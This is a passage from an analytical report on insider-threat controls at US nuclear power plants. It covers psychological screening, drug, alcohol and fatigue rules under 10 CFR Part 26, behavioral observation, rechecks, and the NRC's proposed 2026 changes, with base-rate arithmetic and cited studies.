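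If a plant refused everyone the test flagged, it would turn away about 5,000 harmless people to stop 8 saboteurs, and 2 would still get in. An interview takes a psychologist perhaps an hour per person. It can reveal that a high score came from a recent death in the family, a physical illness or a misread question, or turn up something worth checking against the rest of the file.

An interview has the same base-rate problem. If it were as accurate as the test and its mistakes were unrelated to the test's, it would leave about 6 saboteurs and 250 harmless workers under suspicion. About 2.5% of those still under suspicion would be saboteurs, and nearly 4 of the original 10 saboteurs would have passed either the test or the interview. It therefore makes sense that the psychologist's recommendation goes to a reviewing official who also has the employment, credit and criminal records.

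According to *Comparison of accuracy in predicting emotional instability from MMPI data*, some plants used to interview every employee after the MMPI, while others interviewed only those with abnormal results, a practice known as "interviews by exception". Today's rule requires interviews by exception for most workers and an interview for everyone in a critical job function. An interview might therefore reveal a problem that the test missed in a reactor operator, but a mechanic with a normal test result would not be interviewed.

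### Objections to the assessment

Nobody gets unescorted access without the assessment, so an applicant cannot really refuse to reveal intimate details to a stranger whom the employer chose. The rule does reduce the risk that those details leak. Licensees must store the information securely and generally need the worker's written consent to disclose it, but staff who need it for an access decision, program auditors and NRC representatives may see it without that consent. The psychologists must themselves pass a trustworthiness evaluation.

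Disability discrimination is a harder problem, because a test for psychopathology is designed to pick out people with mental illness, most of whom pose no danger. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical examinations before a job offer. After an offer, an employer may require one if it examines everyone entering the same kind of job. In 2005 a federal appeals court held in Karraker v. Rent-A-Center that the MMPI counted as a medical examination. Nuclear licensees have a defense that most employers lack, since a federal regulation requires them to assess applicants, but it does not require them to reject anyone because of a diagnosis. The assessment must address how a characteristic might affect the person's trustworthiness and reliability, so a reviewing official who refused someone merely for having depression would be misusing the assessment.

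Applicants can also fake good answers and have a strong incentive to do so. The MMPI's validity scales partly guard against this. According to *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace*, one MMPI-2-RF scale detects people who try to make a good impression and another detects people who deceive themselves. Parents in custody disputes face similar pressure to appear healthy. In *MMPI-2-RF Profiles in Child Custody Litigants*, 344 of them scored higher than the general population on both scales and had fewer high scores on the main clinical scales. Nuclear applicants' low scores may partly reflect the same tendency, although healthier people may also be more likely to apply.

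A high score for making a good impression doesn't separate a saboteur from a nervous applicant who wants the job. Practice may also help dishonest applicants. Kelley, Jacobs and Farr (1994), in *Effects of Multiple Administrations of the MMPI for Employee Screening*, studied 1,997 nuclear contract workers who had each taken the same test several times as they moved between jobs. A worker who has seen the questions before and knows which answers led to an interview has an advantage over a first-time applicant. Interviews are harder to prepare for because the interviewer can ask unexpected questions and compare the answers with the file, but a skilled liar may still succeed.

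Finally, the assessment may discourage people from getting help. A reactor operator with depression might avoid a therapist for fear that it will come up at the next five-year assessment, which would leave an untreated operator in the control room. The rule should ease some of this fear, because the 24-hour duty to report applies to the psychologist who conducts the reassessment, not to the worker's own therapist, and a medical finding leads to an evaluation instead of automatic loss of access. But workers may not know or believe this. There is little public evidence on how many nuclear workers avoid treatment for this reason. A plant could reduce the fear by telling workers that treatment alone will not make them lose access, provided its reviewing officials act accordingly.

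## Drug, alcohol and fatigue controls

Most workers take the psychological assessment only once, but a plant can test them for drugs and alcohol on any working day. The tests are part of the fitness-for-duty program under 10 CFR Part 26, which is meant to keep people from working while drugs, alcohol, fatigue or anything else makes them unsafe.

Part 26 leaves less to judgment than the access rule does. A reviewing official may excuse an old conviction, but the regulation sets a minimum penalty for a confirmed positive test that nobody at the plant can waive. The current version dates mostly from 2008. Since November 2023, an amendment has required licensees to test for ecstasy and several more prescription opioids and to use lower cutoffs for cocaine and amphetamines. The June 2026 proposal, which is not final, would change Part 26 again.

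### Five occasions for a test

The current rule requires tests on five occasions:

- before access, usually within the 30 days before the plant grants it;
- at random, with enough tests each year to equal at least 50% of the workers in the program;
- for cause, when a worker's behavior or appearance suggests drug or alcohol use, or the plant receives credible information about it;
- after an event, when a worker's error may have contributed to a serious injury, an excessive release of radiation or a substantial loss of plant safety;
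- as follow-up, without notice, once a worker returns from a violation.

Many for-cause tests depend on colleagues, who must report signs of impairment. For tests after an event, the plant must quickly recognize that the event qualifies. After an injury, the plant has four hours to test, but it may need a day or more to learn whether the injury is serious enough to require a test.

Random tests work only if nobody can predict them. Plants must draw names roughly weekly and include weekends, nights and holidays, but practice varies. In *Rulemaking Plan on Drug and Alcohol Testing*, a paper to the NRC's commissioners, the agency's acting operations chief asked whether one Saturday test a year was enough (Furstenau 2024). Delay gives a drug or alcohol user time to find a way to cheat, but he reported that some sites let workers take the whole time allowed, such as an hour, instead of reporting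 as soon as practicable.

### Confirming a result

A breath test measures alcohol on site. A blood alcohol level of 0.04% counts as positive, or 0.02% for someone who has been at work for two hours, since the body clears alcohol over time.

Drug tests take longer. The worker normally gives urine in private, and a collector checks its temperature. A laboratory certified by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then screens the specimen for each drug and checks that it is genuine, undiluted urine. If the screen is positive, the laboratory runs a second, more precise test before reporting the result.

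Laboratories make mistakes, so each licensee must send them at least 10 disguised samples of known content every quarter. *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023), an NRC staff presentation to a federal advisory board on drug testing, describes a sample containing an opioid that a laboratory reported as negative because an operator had typed the wrong test code. The 2026 proposal would keep the disguised samples but end licensees' yearly audits of the laboratories, on the grounds that HHS inspects each one twice a year.

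Before a positive laboratory result can count as a violation, the medical review officer, a physician, interviews the worker and looks for a legitimate explanation, such as a valid prescription. If the physician finds one, the worker has not violated the policy.

Under the current rule, a worker who admits taking someone else's prescription medicine, such as a relative's painkiller, does not count as testing positive unless the physician also finds clinical signs of abuse. The 2026 proposal would make the admission enough for a positive result, as it already is in other federal testing programs.

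Medical review officers also decide whether a worker tried to cheat on a drug test. In the most common case that Furstenau described, the first specimen is too warm or too cold and contains no drugs. The worker then gives a second under direct observation, and it tests positive. Sometimes both specimens are free of drugs, but their chemistry differs so much that they could not have come from the same person. Furstenau found that the officers had judged these cases inconsistently, which is serious because the penalty is a permanent ban.

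### Minimum penalties

| Conduct | Minimum penalty under the current rule |
|---|---|
| First confirmed positive test | Loss of access for 14 days |
| Second confirmed positive test | Denial of access for 5 years |
| Using, selling or possessing illegal drugs, or drinking alcohol, inside the protected area | Denial of access for 5 years |
| Resigning to avoid the penalty for a first violation | Denial of access for 5 years |
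| Any further violation after a 5-year denial | Permanent denial |
| Any attempt to cheat a test | Permanent denial |

These are minimums, and a licensee may impose more. After the 14 days, a worker can return only if a substance abuse expert has evaluated them and recommended treatment and follow-up tests, and the employer may dismiss them instead. Other licensees can see the violation.

Cheating on a drug or alcohol test brings a lifetime loss of access, while a first positive result brings a loss of at least 14 days. The difference is meant to deter cheating, but it may not deter a traveling contractor, for whom two weeks without access can mean losing the whole outage job.

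The ban can also apply to someone who did nothing wrong. A worker who cannot produce enough urine gets up to 40 ounces of water and three hours to try again. A worker who still cannot has five business days to see a suitable physician. If no medical reason emerges by then, the plant must treat the failure as a refusal and bar the worker permanently. The 2026 proposal would allow 10 business days when the worker has a good reason for the delay.

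The ban covers only cheating in the testing process. Furstenau reported that plants had found cheating products in a backpack at the entrance and in a desk drawer, and suggested making possession alone a ground for permanent denial. The NRC did not include that change in its 2026 proposal.

### How many workers fail

Licensees must report their results to the NRC every year, with separate figures for employees and contractors, but the public record is limited. The NRC's web list of full annual summaries, last updated in September 2020, stops at 2015. The most recent national figures the NRC has presented appear to be in its 2023 slides, which cover attempts to cheat.

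| Year | Detected attempts to cheat | Share of drug testing violations | Found at tests before access | By contractors or vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 305 | 31.9% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| 2018 | 298 | 31.0% | 77.5% | 95.6% |
| 2019 | 307 | 34.5% | 73.3% | 97.4% |
| 2020 | 288 | 34.4% | 74.7% | 96.2% |
| 2021 | 274 | 29.2% | 71.9% | 94.5% |
| 2022 (draft) | 264 | 29.6% | 76.2% | 93.6% |

Dividing the attempts by their share of violations gives about 890 drug testing violations in 2022, and between roughly 840 and 960 in each of the other years. Plants ran about 150,000 tests a year in the period the published summaries cover. At that volume, about 0.6% of tests end in a violation. For-cause tests have by far the highest violation rate, because the plant already has a reason for suspicion, and random tests have one of the lowest.

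According to the NRC's 2026 proposal, contractors test positive two to three times as often as licensees' employees in both pre-access and random tests. *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* also found substantially higher rates among contractors in random tests, but similar rates for nuclear workers as a whole and transport workers. The gap between contractors and employees probably exists partly because plants have already removed many permanent employees who would fail, and those who remain have usually passed tests for years.

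The NRC's proposal attributes 25 to 30% of drug testing violations each year to cheating, slightly below the figures in the table. The share may have fallen since 2022, or the NRC may have rounded loosely. The count covers only people who were caught, so someone who passes with synthetic urine is recorded as testing negative.

Most detected cheating on drug and alcohol tests happens at the pre-access test, because applicants know roughly when it is coming. Most applicants are also contractors, for whom it is nearly the only test that matters. With a 50% annual random testing rate, someone who works a five-week outage has only about a 5% chance of a random test.

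### Random tests at 50% and at 25%

The 2026 proposal would cut the random testing rate from 50% to 25% for most of the licensees' own employees. The rate would stay at 50% for contractors, licensed reactor operators, security staff, the people who run the testing program, and supervisors who direct safety or security work.

A 50% annual random testing rate can leave more than half the workforce untested in a given year, because some people are tested two or three times. Suppose a plant draws names every week and returns each name to the pool. To reach 50% over the year, each worker must have about a 1 in 104 chance of being drawn in any week. The chance of not being drawn all year is (103/104)^52, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one test is about 39%. At a 25% rate, the weekly chance is 1 in 208, and the chance of at least one test in a year is about 22%.

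| Time at work | Chance of no random test at 50% | Chance of no random test at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 78% |
| 3 years | 22% | 47% |
| 5 years | 8% | 29% |

A test also has to fall while the drug is still detectable. A daily cocaine user who doesn't cheat on the test will fail the first random one, which comes after two years on average at the current testing rate and four at the proposed rate. A monthly user whose urine tests positive for about three days after each use is detectable about a tenth of the time. Their chance of being caught in a year is about 5% now and would be about 2.5% under the proposal.

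Random testing therefore catches few occasional users at either rate, so its main value must be deterrence. It is hard to say how much deterrence would be lost at the lower rate. A worker with a well-paid career at stake may fear a 22% chance of a test almost as much as a 39% chance, especially if they don't know the rate.

The NRC bases the cut on about 35 years of data, which show low rates of positive tests and very little cheating among licensees' employees. It makes sense to test less when fewer people would fail. At a licensee with 10,000 employees, 0.2% of whom would fail on any given day, cutting random tests from 5,000 to 2,500 would reduce the number of people caught from 10 to 5. The law firm Pillsbury expects meaningful savings for utilities.

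The weakness in this argument is that those employees behaved well while facing a testing rate of at least 50%, so their record cannot show how they would behave at 25%. The cheating figures are also a little less reassuring than the NRC implies. Contractors' share of detected attempts fell from 97.7% in 2017 to 93.6% in 2022, which leaves about 7 attempts by employees in 2017 and 17 in 2022. Both numbers are small, and the 2022 data were drafts.

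One way to hedge is to tie the random testing rate to the share of workers who test positive, as trucking regulators do. They raised their rate from 25% back to 50% in 2020 after positives reached 1%. The NRC describes no such trigger in its proposal. An earlier NRC proposal, made when the rate was 100%, would have lowered it for employees but not for contractors.

The list of people who would stay at 50% also has gaps. It leaves out network administrators employed by the plant, even though they hold a critical job function under the access rule, and mechanics who repair safety equipment but don't supervise anyone.

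### Saliva instead of urine

Under the current rule, a plant may test saliva (oral fluid) only when it would otherwise have to watch the worker urinate. The 2026 proposal would let plants use it on all five testing occasions, mainly to prevent cheating. A collector can watch a worker put a swab in their mouth without embarrassing them, so the worker has no private moment to swap the specimen. Saliva testing would also help people who cannot produce urine on demand. About 200 of the 264 attempts to cheat in 2022 were in tests given before workers had access, where switching to saliva would have the most effect.

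The drawback of saliva tests is that they detect most drugs for only a day or two, while urine tests can detect marijuana for weeks in a heavy user. An applicant who knows the test date could stop for a few days and pass without cheating. Saliva is better suited to for-cause and post-event tests, where the plant wants to know about recent use. For tests before access, plants would have to choose between urine, which is easy to cheat, and saliva, which is easier to prepare for. The change would be optional, so plants could keep using urine tests despite the cheating problem.

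In May 2026, the NRC proposed separate rules for microreactors. According to Pillsbury, these would also allow hair tests and entrance scanners that passively check for drugs or alcohol. A positive result from either would generally lead to a for-cause test, not directly to a penalty.

### Training every two years

Everyone in the program learns to recognize impairment in others, and the current rule requires refresher training about every 12 months. The 2026 proposal would extend the interval to 24 months. A plant would still have to retrain people sooner if someone failed to follow the procedures or an audit found serious problems.

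The longer interval would save thousands of hours of work a year and match the one for advanced reactors under Part 53. Workers may still need an annual reminder of the subtler signs of impairment or of whom to call, though few need one to recognize a drunk colleague. The NRC justifies the change by consistency and lower cost but offers no evidence on how much workers forget in the second year. It could have tested this easily by comparing quiz scores 12 and 24 months after training.

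### Limits on working hours

Fatigue belongs in the same program because a tired operator can make the same mistakes as a drunk one. In laboratory studies, people awake for about 17 hours performed roughly as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, above the level at which a nuclear worker loses access. No breath test exists for fatigue, so the rule limits work hours. In *Fitness For Duty Programs*, an earlier proposed rule, the NRC presented worker fatigue as a danger to security as well as safety.

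The limits in force apply to operators, armed guards, people who maintain the most safety-significant equipment and some emergency staff, but not to everyone with access. These workers may work no more than:

- 16 hours in any 24;
- 26 hours in any 48;
- 72 hours in any seven days.

Workers must have at least 10 hours off between work periods, with a shorter break allowed for some shift changes, and 34 hours off in a row in any nine days. The plant must also either give them a minimum number of days off or limit their average to 54 hours a week over several weeks. The requirements for days off are looser during the first 60 days of an outage. A supervisor may waive the limits only to prevent or deal with a threat to safety or security, and must assess the worker first. Workers can also declare themselves too tired to continue.

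Hours worked are an imperfect measure of fatigue. By the end of a legal 16-hour shift, a worker has usually been awake for 17 hours or more. The rule also does not ensure that workers sleep during their time off.

The 2026 proposal would add an exception for "sequestration", when a storm, epidemic or similar event keeps staff on site. Plants could use alternative work-hour limits for up to 60 days, like those the NRC allowed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some crews could work up to 86 hours in seven days. Plants would not have to spend time approving a waiver for each worker when, for example, a hurricane has closed the roads and the relief crew cannot get in. However, 60 days is a long time to work such hours, and most storms pass within a few days.

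The NRC would also stop requiring annual reports on waivers and fatigue. It points out that waivers have declined since 2009 and that inspectors could still read the records at each plant. But the NRC knows about the decline from those reports, and without them it would be harder to notice a rise in waivers across many plants at once.

### Impaired workers and deliberate insiders

Drug and alcohol testing is far better at finding impaired workers than insiders who intend harm, because a saboteur who stays sober will pass every test. So would a sober thief at an AI developer that tested its staff.

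The earlier example assumed 10 would-be saboteurs among 100,000 workers. If drug users were no more likely than other workers to be would-be saboteurs, the 900 or so violators each year would include one about once every 11 years. Even if drug users were ten times as likely, the tests would catch about one would-be saboteur a year, without showing which violator it was.

Attempts to cheat on a drug test are more informative. Someone who hides synthetic urine under their clothes has planned a deception and tried to defeat a control meant to protect the plant. This is direct evidence of untrustworthiness, which helps to explain the permanent ban. But the motive is nearly always to hide drug use and keep a job, and a saboteur who doesn't use drugs has no reason to cheat.

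The program reduces the insider threat more indirectly than directly. It removes addicted workers, who are among the easiest for an outsider to recruit or blackmail. Sober, rested guards and alarm operators are also more likely to notice a colleague who opens a door without authorization.

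## Behavioral observation and continuing review

Background checks and psychological tests describe a worker at the time of the application. Ten years later the same worker may be deep in debt or furious with a manager, and the plant depends mainly on coworkers to notice. The current rule requires everyone with access to watch for and report concerning behavior, and it adds reviews at fixed intervals. The NRC's June 2026 proposal, which is not final, would loosen several of the reviews but keep the duty to report.

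### Training and the duty to report

Under section 73.56(f) in the eCFR, workers must complete behavioral observation training before they get access. They must pass a comprehensive examination on detecting conduct that could endanger the public, including signs that someone might commit radiological sabotage. Anyone who fails must take more training and try again. Once trained, workers must take a refresher about every 12 months or pass the examination again instead. Plants may teach the course through lectures, videos, computer lessons or assigned reading, so some workers may discuss real cases with an instructor while others only view slides.

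The fitness-for-duty rules impose a parallel duty. The NRC's *Behavioral observation* (2008) covers drugs, alcohol, fatigue and any other impairment that could put the public at risk. Section 73.56 is broader because it also covers people who are dangerous but not impaired.

A worker who notices concerning behavior must report it to a supervisor, another manager the plant has designated, or the reviewing official. Reporting directly to the official is useful when the concern is about the supervisor. A supervisor or manager who receives a report must promptly pass it to the official, who must then reassess the reported person's access. A supervisor therefore has no authority to drop a report, even if the behavior seems temporary and the person is otherwise a good worker.

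The official chooses what the reassessment covers. If there is reason to doubt the person's trustworthiness, however, the official must administratively withdraw or terminate their access during the inquiry, without waiting for proof.

Guards, managers and the reviewing official are all under observation. The duty to report applies regardless of rank, so a cleaner with access must report worrying conduct by a site manager. Section 73.56 does not specify how far this duty extends into private life. For plants licensed under Part 53, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Behavioral observation* expressly requires workers to report worrying conduct off site as well.

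### What workers learn to look for

An older NRC regulatory guide described the purpose of observation as detecting changes in behavior that could lead to harmful acts if nobody dealt with them. To see a change, an observer has to know how the person normally behaves, so observation works well for a crew that has shared a shift for years and poorly for contractors who arrive for a five-week outage. Colleagues may notice that a contract electrician is drunk, but they cannot tell that he has become withdrawn.

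Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared programs at nuclear plants, federal agencies and airports for the NRC's *Best Practices for Behavioral Observation Programs at Operating Power Reactors* (2014). Most programs looked for signs of drug and alcohol use, fatigue, mental or emotional trouble, crime and terrorism. The signs of impairment are well established. For example, heroin and similar drugs cause small pupils and drowsiness, while cocaine and other stimulants cause large pupils and restlessness.

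For deliberate threats, the 2009 edition of the industry manual gives two examples. One is unusual interest in security or operations outside a person's own job, and the other is frequent unexplained absence from assigned work. The Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons complex, uses a longer list in its Human Reliability Program for people in its most sensitive jobs. They must report colleagues who show signs such as:

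- deceit, or conduct that leads to an arrest or criminal investigation;
- threats or attempts to destroy property or life, including their own;
- repeated financial irresponsibility;
- drug abuse or an alcohol disorder;
- hostility toward colleagues or authority, or uncontrolled anger;
- violations of safety or security procedures;
- marked changes in mood, or an inability to cope with stress.

Many harmless people would show at least one sign on this list during a divorce. The Oak Ridge researchers still advised against a points system in which a set number of signs triggers action, because one sign alone can be serious enough. Their advice is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever reads the report.

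Terrorists are harder to describe. The researchers cited a Library of Congress study that found no single terrorist personality and no visible trait that identifies terrorists. They also expected a committed terrorist to follow site rules and avoid attention. Even so, they suggested that training discuss social isolation and an uncompromising ideology, which other writers associate with terrorism. A plant should be wary of this advice, because many shy or devout people have both traits.

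The manual's examples are more useful because they concern what a person does at the plant. A guard who heard a question about alarm response times could tell that it was odd, but a background investigator could not.

Another difference is that the manual has everyone learn to the same level. The researchers wanted more training for supervisors and reviewing officials, who have to decide whether several small incidents together indicate a problem. That is harder than recognizing a drunk colleague, and the general course does little to prepare anyone for it.

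### One report, from the shop floor to a decision

Suppose a mechanic sees an instrument technician in a switchgear room, a vital area, on a day when no instrument job is scheduled there. A guard has mentioned that the technician asked how quickly the armed response team could reach that building. On Monday afternoon the mechanic tells a supervisor, who calls the reviewing official within the hour.

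Oak Ridge researchers explained that plants should document even minor reports because one stray visit may be a mistake, but several could mean that someone is gathering information. In an example similar to theirs, a worker reports a technician for being in a corridor where he had no job, and an official accepts his explanation that he took a wrong turn. If nobody records that visit, a second one six weeks later would also look like a mistake.

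The official now has reason for doubt and administratively withdraws the technician's access. Security disables his badge. His supervisor follows the researchers' suggested steps for removing someone from duty by telling the technician in private, giving him the reasons in writing and informing his union representative. If he had smelled of alcohol, the plant would also have required him to take a for-cause test. A professional who assesses a worker's fitness after such an observation must do so face to face.

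Over the next two days the official compares the technician's badge records with the work orders and interviews the technician, the guard and the mechanic. The official may also order a new criminal or credit check. Suppose the technician has applied to join the guard force, and the work orders show that he had swapped jobs with a colleague and nobody had updated the schedule. The official restores his access, and the technician does not have to disclose the withdrawal when he applies to another plant.

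Suppose the badge records show five visits to the switchgear room without a work order, and the technician admits to only one. The official still does not know why he was there, but the false answers are a reason to end his access for cause. Other licensees would see the unfavorable termination, and he could ask for a review. If the evidence pointed to planned sabotage, the plant would also bring in the NRC and the FBI.

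The official in this example has to decide whether the technician can be trusted with access, and does not have to prove a plot. The official can therefore act early, but an innocent person who panics and lies in the interview may lose their job.

### Arrests, yearly reviews and rechecks

Workers must also promptly report their own arrests, charges and convictions, along with any other legal action that could lead to jail, a court order or a court appearance. The reviewing official must evaluate the matter on the day the report arrives and decide again whether the person should have access.

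A supervisor also reviews each worker at least once a year. If the supervisor has not seen enough of the worker to have an informed opinion, the worker must have an interview as well. The interview requirement covers people who get little ordinary observation because they work alone or on a different shift from their manager.

The licensee must repeat the criminal history and credit checks within five years of the last ones, and complete both within 30 days of each other. For people in critical job functions the limit is three years, and the licensee may shorten it further for particular jobs. The rule lists these functions:

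- security managers, supervisors and instructors who know the plant's defensive strategy in detail;
- people who can grant access, including access authorization managers;
- people who search for weapons, explosives and other contraband;
- network administrators and others with access to, or extensive knowledge of, the plant's protected computer systems;
- armed officers, alarm station operators, response team leaders and armorers;
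- reactor operators, and the operators who run plant equipment under their direction.

All of these people could defeat a safeguard, let an accomplice in or operate the plant in a harmful way. Rank has little to do with who is on the list. A junior guard who searches bags is on it, while an engineer who designs changes to the emergency cooling system may not be. A mechanic who repairs the emergency pumps is not on it, although that mechanic could do serious damage.

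If a recheck, a required psychological reassessment or the yearly review is late, the licensee must administratively withdraw the person's access until it is complete. This gives managers a strong reason to meet the deadlines, since missing one can take a reactor operator off the schedule.

The rechecks mainly matter for workers who hide something. If an arrest is equally likely at any point in a five-year cycle and the worker tells nobody, the plant will learn about it at the next check, on average two and a half years after the arrest. For critical job functions, the average is a year and a half.

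By contrast, the 31-day reapproval of vital-area lists depends only on whether each person still needs access. A technician who moves to another project should lose entry to the old area within about a month, even if nobody doubts his honesty. This limits what even a trusted insider could reach.

### Whether colleagues notice and report

There appears to be no public count of how many reports nuclear workers make about each other, or of how many of those reports lead to a loss of access. The Oak Ridge researchers found that none of the programs they compared had well-defined performance measures. Performance is hard to measure partly because a program that deters people leaves few incidents to count. Evidence on whether observation works therefore has to come mostly from other settings.

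*Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, examined 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged computer systems. In 80% of the cases, the insider had behaved in a worrying way at work before the attack. Most of the insiders held a grievance, and many had already lost their jobs.

These figures show that many saboteurs gave warning signs, but they do not measure how well those signs predict sabotage, because the study had no comparison group of angry employees who did nothing. The investigators also knew how each case ended, which makes earlier behavior look more ominous. An insider paid or blackmailed by an outsider may show no anger.

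People who notice a problem often keep quiet about it. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, studied why federal employees with clearances seldom reported each other. Interviews and group discussions suggested that people would report an obvious breach, such as passing classified documents to a foreigner, but were reluctant to report a colleague's drinking or money problems, which they saw as private and unrelated to security. What people say in a discussion group is weak evidence of what they would do, but the finding is plausible. Such reluctance would weaken a program that relies on early signs, because most of them are personal.

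Nuclear workers may report somewhat more because they have explicit training and a legal duty, and can lose their own access if they break the program's rules. A reactor accident is also easier to picture than the harm from a leaked file.

Reports are useless if the people who receive them do nothing. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) warned organizations not to assume that they will read red flags properly. One of their cases was Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. His extremist statements had alarmed colleagues during his training, yet his superiors gave him favorable evaluations. The guide collects famous failures and would probably miss plots that a colleague's report quietly ended, so it can show how observation fails but not how often.

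Section 73.56 requires every report to be passed to one reviewing official, which partly addresses the Hasan problem. The Oak Ridge researchers drew the same lesson from the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech, where several people and departments each knew of worrying incidents but nobody had put them together.

Another worry is that people don't feel personally responsible for a duty that everyone shares. The Oak Ridge review cites a 2004 article by Sagan, who called this "social shirking" and illustrated it with the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 witnesses supposedly ignored. Later research found that the number was exaggerated and that some neighbors did try to help, so the story is weak evidence for the argument.

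Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment is better evidence. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom until a recording made it sound as if one of them was having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. That is almost the same as for a single listener who believes they are alone, so the extra witnesses would hardly change the overall chance of help. A plant has some advantages over the experiment, since its workers have days to decide and know that the duty is theirs. But the warning signs there are much less clear than a seizure, and colleagues do not decide independently,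 so ten people who all like the technician may all stay silent.

Detecting fear or deception in strangers is a different skill, and the evidence for it is poor. The Oak Ridge researchers were interested in airport programs where officers look for signs of either in passengers, but they admitted that the data were limited. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the research in 2013 and found that people who judged deception from behavior were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nuclear programs rely less on this skill, because workers mostly report what someone they know has done.

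Plants could collect some evidence themselves at little cost. The researchers suggested that when a drug test after an accident is positive, the plant should ask why no coworker had raised a concern. Plants could ask the same question after every positive random test. If colleagues had reported 30% of those workers beforehand, the plant would have a rough idea of how well employees notice and report drug use, but it would still know very little about how well they notice sabotage.

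### False reports, bias and damaged trust

Sabotage is so rare that nearly everyone reported by a colleague or flagged by a psychological test will be harmless. Being reported harms a person less than being refused access, but a contractor who loses three days of a short job to an inquiry may not get the next one, and other workers will notice that the contractor's badge has stopped working.

The Oak Ridge researchers conceded that behavioral reports produce more false positives than drug tests do. They proposed a second reviewer where practical, clear rules on who may see a report, and a policy for handling the records after the plant resolves the matter. A plant could also keep paying a worker who is briefly withdrawn, so that the company bears the cost of a mistaken report. This might make colleagues more willing to report, because a mistake would do less harm.

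Bias is harder to correct, because the person reporting may not be aware of it. A foreign accent can make an ordinary question about the plant sound suspicious. In the airport program, more than 30 officers at Boston's Logan airport complained in 2012 that colleagues were using racial, ethnic or religious profiling. The Transportation Security Administration maintained that its officers did not do this.

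Training people to describe conduct instead of character should help. An official can check a report that someone "was in the switchgear room without a work order" but not a report that he "seems secretive." A reviewing official could also compare how often workers report foreign nationals or members of minority groups, and how often those reports are substantiated, with the rates for other workers. If reports about one group prove unfounded more often, workers are probably reporting its members on weaker grounds.

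Some people object to colleagues watching each other because workers who fear a report may stop telling anyone that they are exhausted or drinking too much, and the program then loses the information it needs most. One response is to connect observation to help. The researchers found that at the Kansas health department, a worrying observation can lead to a referral to a network of caregivers, who assess the employee quickly and draw up a treatment plan. Nuclear plants have employee assistance programs that could play this role, and fitness-for-duty training already has to cover them. People are more likely to report a friend if they expect the report to lead to treatment rather than firing.

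### Reports against workers who raise safety concerns

The worst abuse would be a manager using the program to get rid of someone who complains about safety. "Hostility toward authority" is on the Energy Department's list, and a manager could easily apply that label to an engineer who refuses to approve a pump test.

In *Diaz-Robainas v. Florida Power & Light*, a 1990s whistleblower case, the Secretary of Labor sided with a nuclear engineer whose employer had ordered a psychological evaluation after he raised safety complaints. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a group often critical of the industry, links severe safety problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio to managers who ignored workers or retaliated against them. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that corrosion had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The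 problems at these two plants are evidence that retaliation can harm safety, but they don't show that managers there misused behavioral observation.

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids licensees and contractors to fire or otherwise punish a worker for raising safety concerns with the employer or the NRC. A worker who is punished for this can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay, and the NRC can fine the company. The rule still allows action against a worker on other legitimate grounds. Otherwise, a dangerous insider could gain immunity by filing a complaint.

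This protection mostly works after the worker has lost access. The worker then has to show that the stated reason was a pretext, which is difficult when that reason is a matter of judgment such as trustworthiness. A licensee could reduce the risk of retaliation in advance by checking whether a reported person has recently raised a safety concern. If so, someone outside the reporting manager's chain of command should handle the case.

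People who make reports may also fear reprisal. The Oak Ridge researchers thought apprentices, trainees and new employees would be especially reluctant to report. They wanted employers to state plainly that they would not tolerate bullying or reprisals, even when the report concerned a supervisor or a guard.

### Fewer rechecks under the 2026 proposal

The NRC's June 2026 proposal would remove the credit recheck for everyone, including people in critical job functions. The NRC argues that a credit history is important when a person first applies, but that operating experience shows little value in rechecking it. It considers the criminal recheck and behavioral observation more effective.

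The NRC may be right that credit rechecks rarely lead to a loss of access, but it gives no figures. Its argument is also a little odd, because the other controls tend to miss debt. Falling behind on a mortgage is not a crime, so it won't appear in an FBI record. Colleagues may never hear about it, and the research on federal employees suggests they would be reluctant to report it. A cheap compromise would be to keep the recheck only for the critical job functions.

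The proposal would also limit the yearly supervisory review to workers whose supervisors don't see them often enough to form an informed opinion. The NRC regards the review as redundant for the others because their supervisors are already watching them. That seems right for most workers, and it would spare supervisors a good deal of paperwork. But those supervisors would no longer have to commit to an opinion of each worker. A supervisor who has worked closely with someone for ten years may be especially reluctant to report them unprompted, but may find it harder to endorse them in writing while knowing about a problem than to say nothing.

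With a third change, licensees could do criminal rechecks less often if they joined a federal monitoring program such as Rap Back under an agreement with the NRC. Rap Back is an FBI subscription service that notifies an organization when new criminal activity appears for a person whose fingerprints it has submitted.

Rap Back would clearly improve the detection of arrests. A worker who hides an arrest could currently go undetected for years, but under Rap Back the plant might know within days. It would also learn that the worker had failed to report the arrest, which is sufficient cause to end access. The FBI keeps searching a worker's prints for as long as the subscription lasts, though the service has the usual limits of fingerprint records.

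The NRC would let the same licensees reapprove their vital-area lists less often, which is harder to justify. The monthly review limits where people can go, even if they have clean records. Rap Back would not replace it, because an arrest notice doesn't show whether a technician still needs to enter the switchgear room.

At new plants, the full program would begin when the company first loads fuel into the reactor, rather than when fuel enters the protected area. The NRC notes that unused fuel is no more dangerous once it arrives on site, and it allowed the same delay at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2021. That reasoning is about the fuel, but the Oak Ridge researchers were worried about the equipment. During construction, many more people can reach exposed pumps and open electrical panels, and an adversary could plant a fault that appears only after the reactor starts. Construction workers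 on safety equipment are currently in a fitness-for-duty program, which generally includes observation but focuses on impairment. The same proposal would let companies escort these workers instead of putting them in that program.

### A lighter program for lower-risk plants

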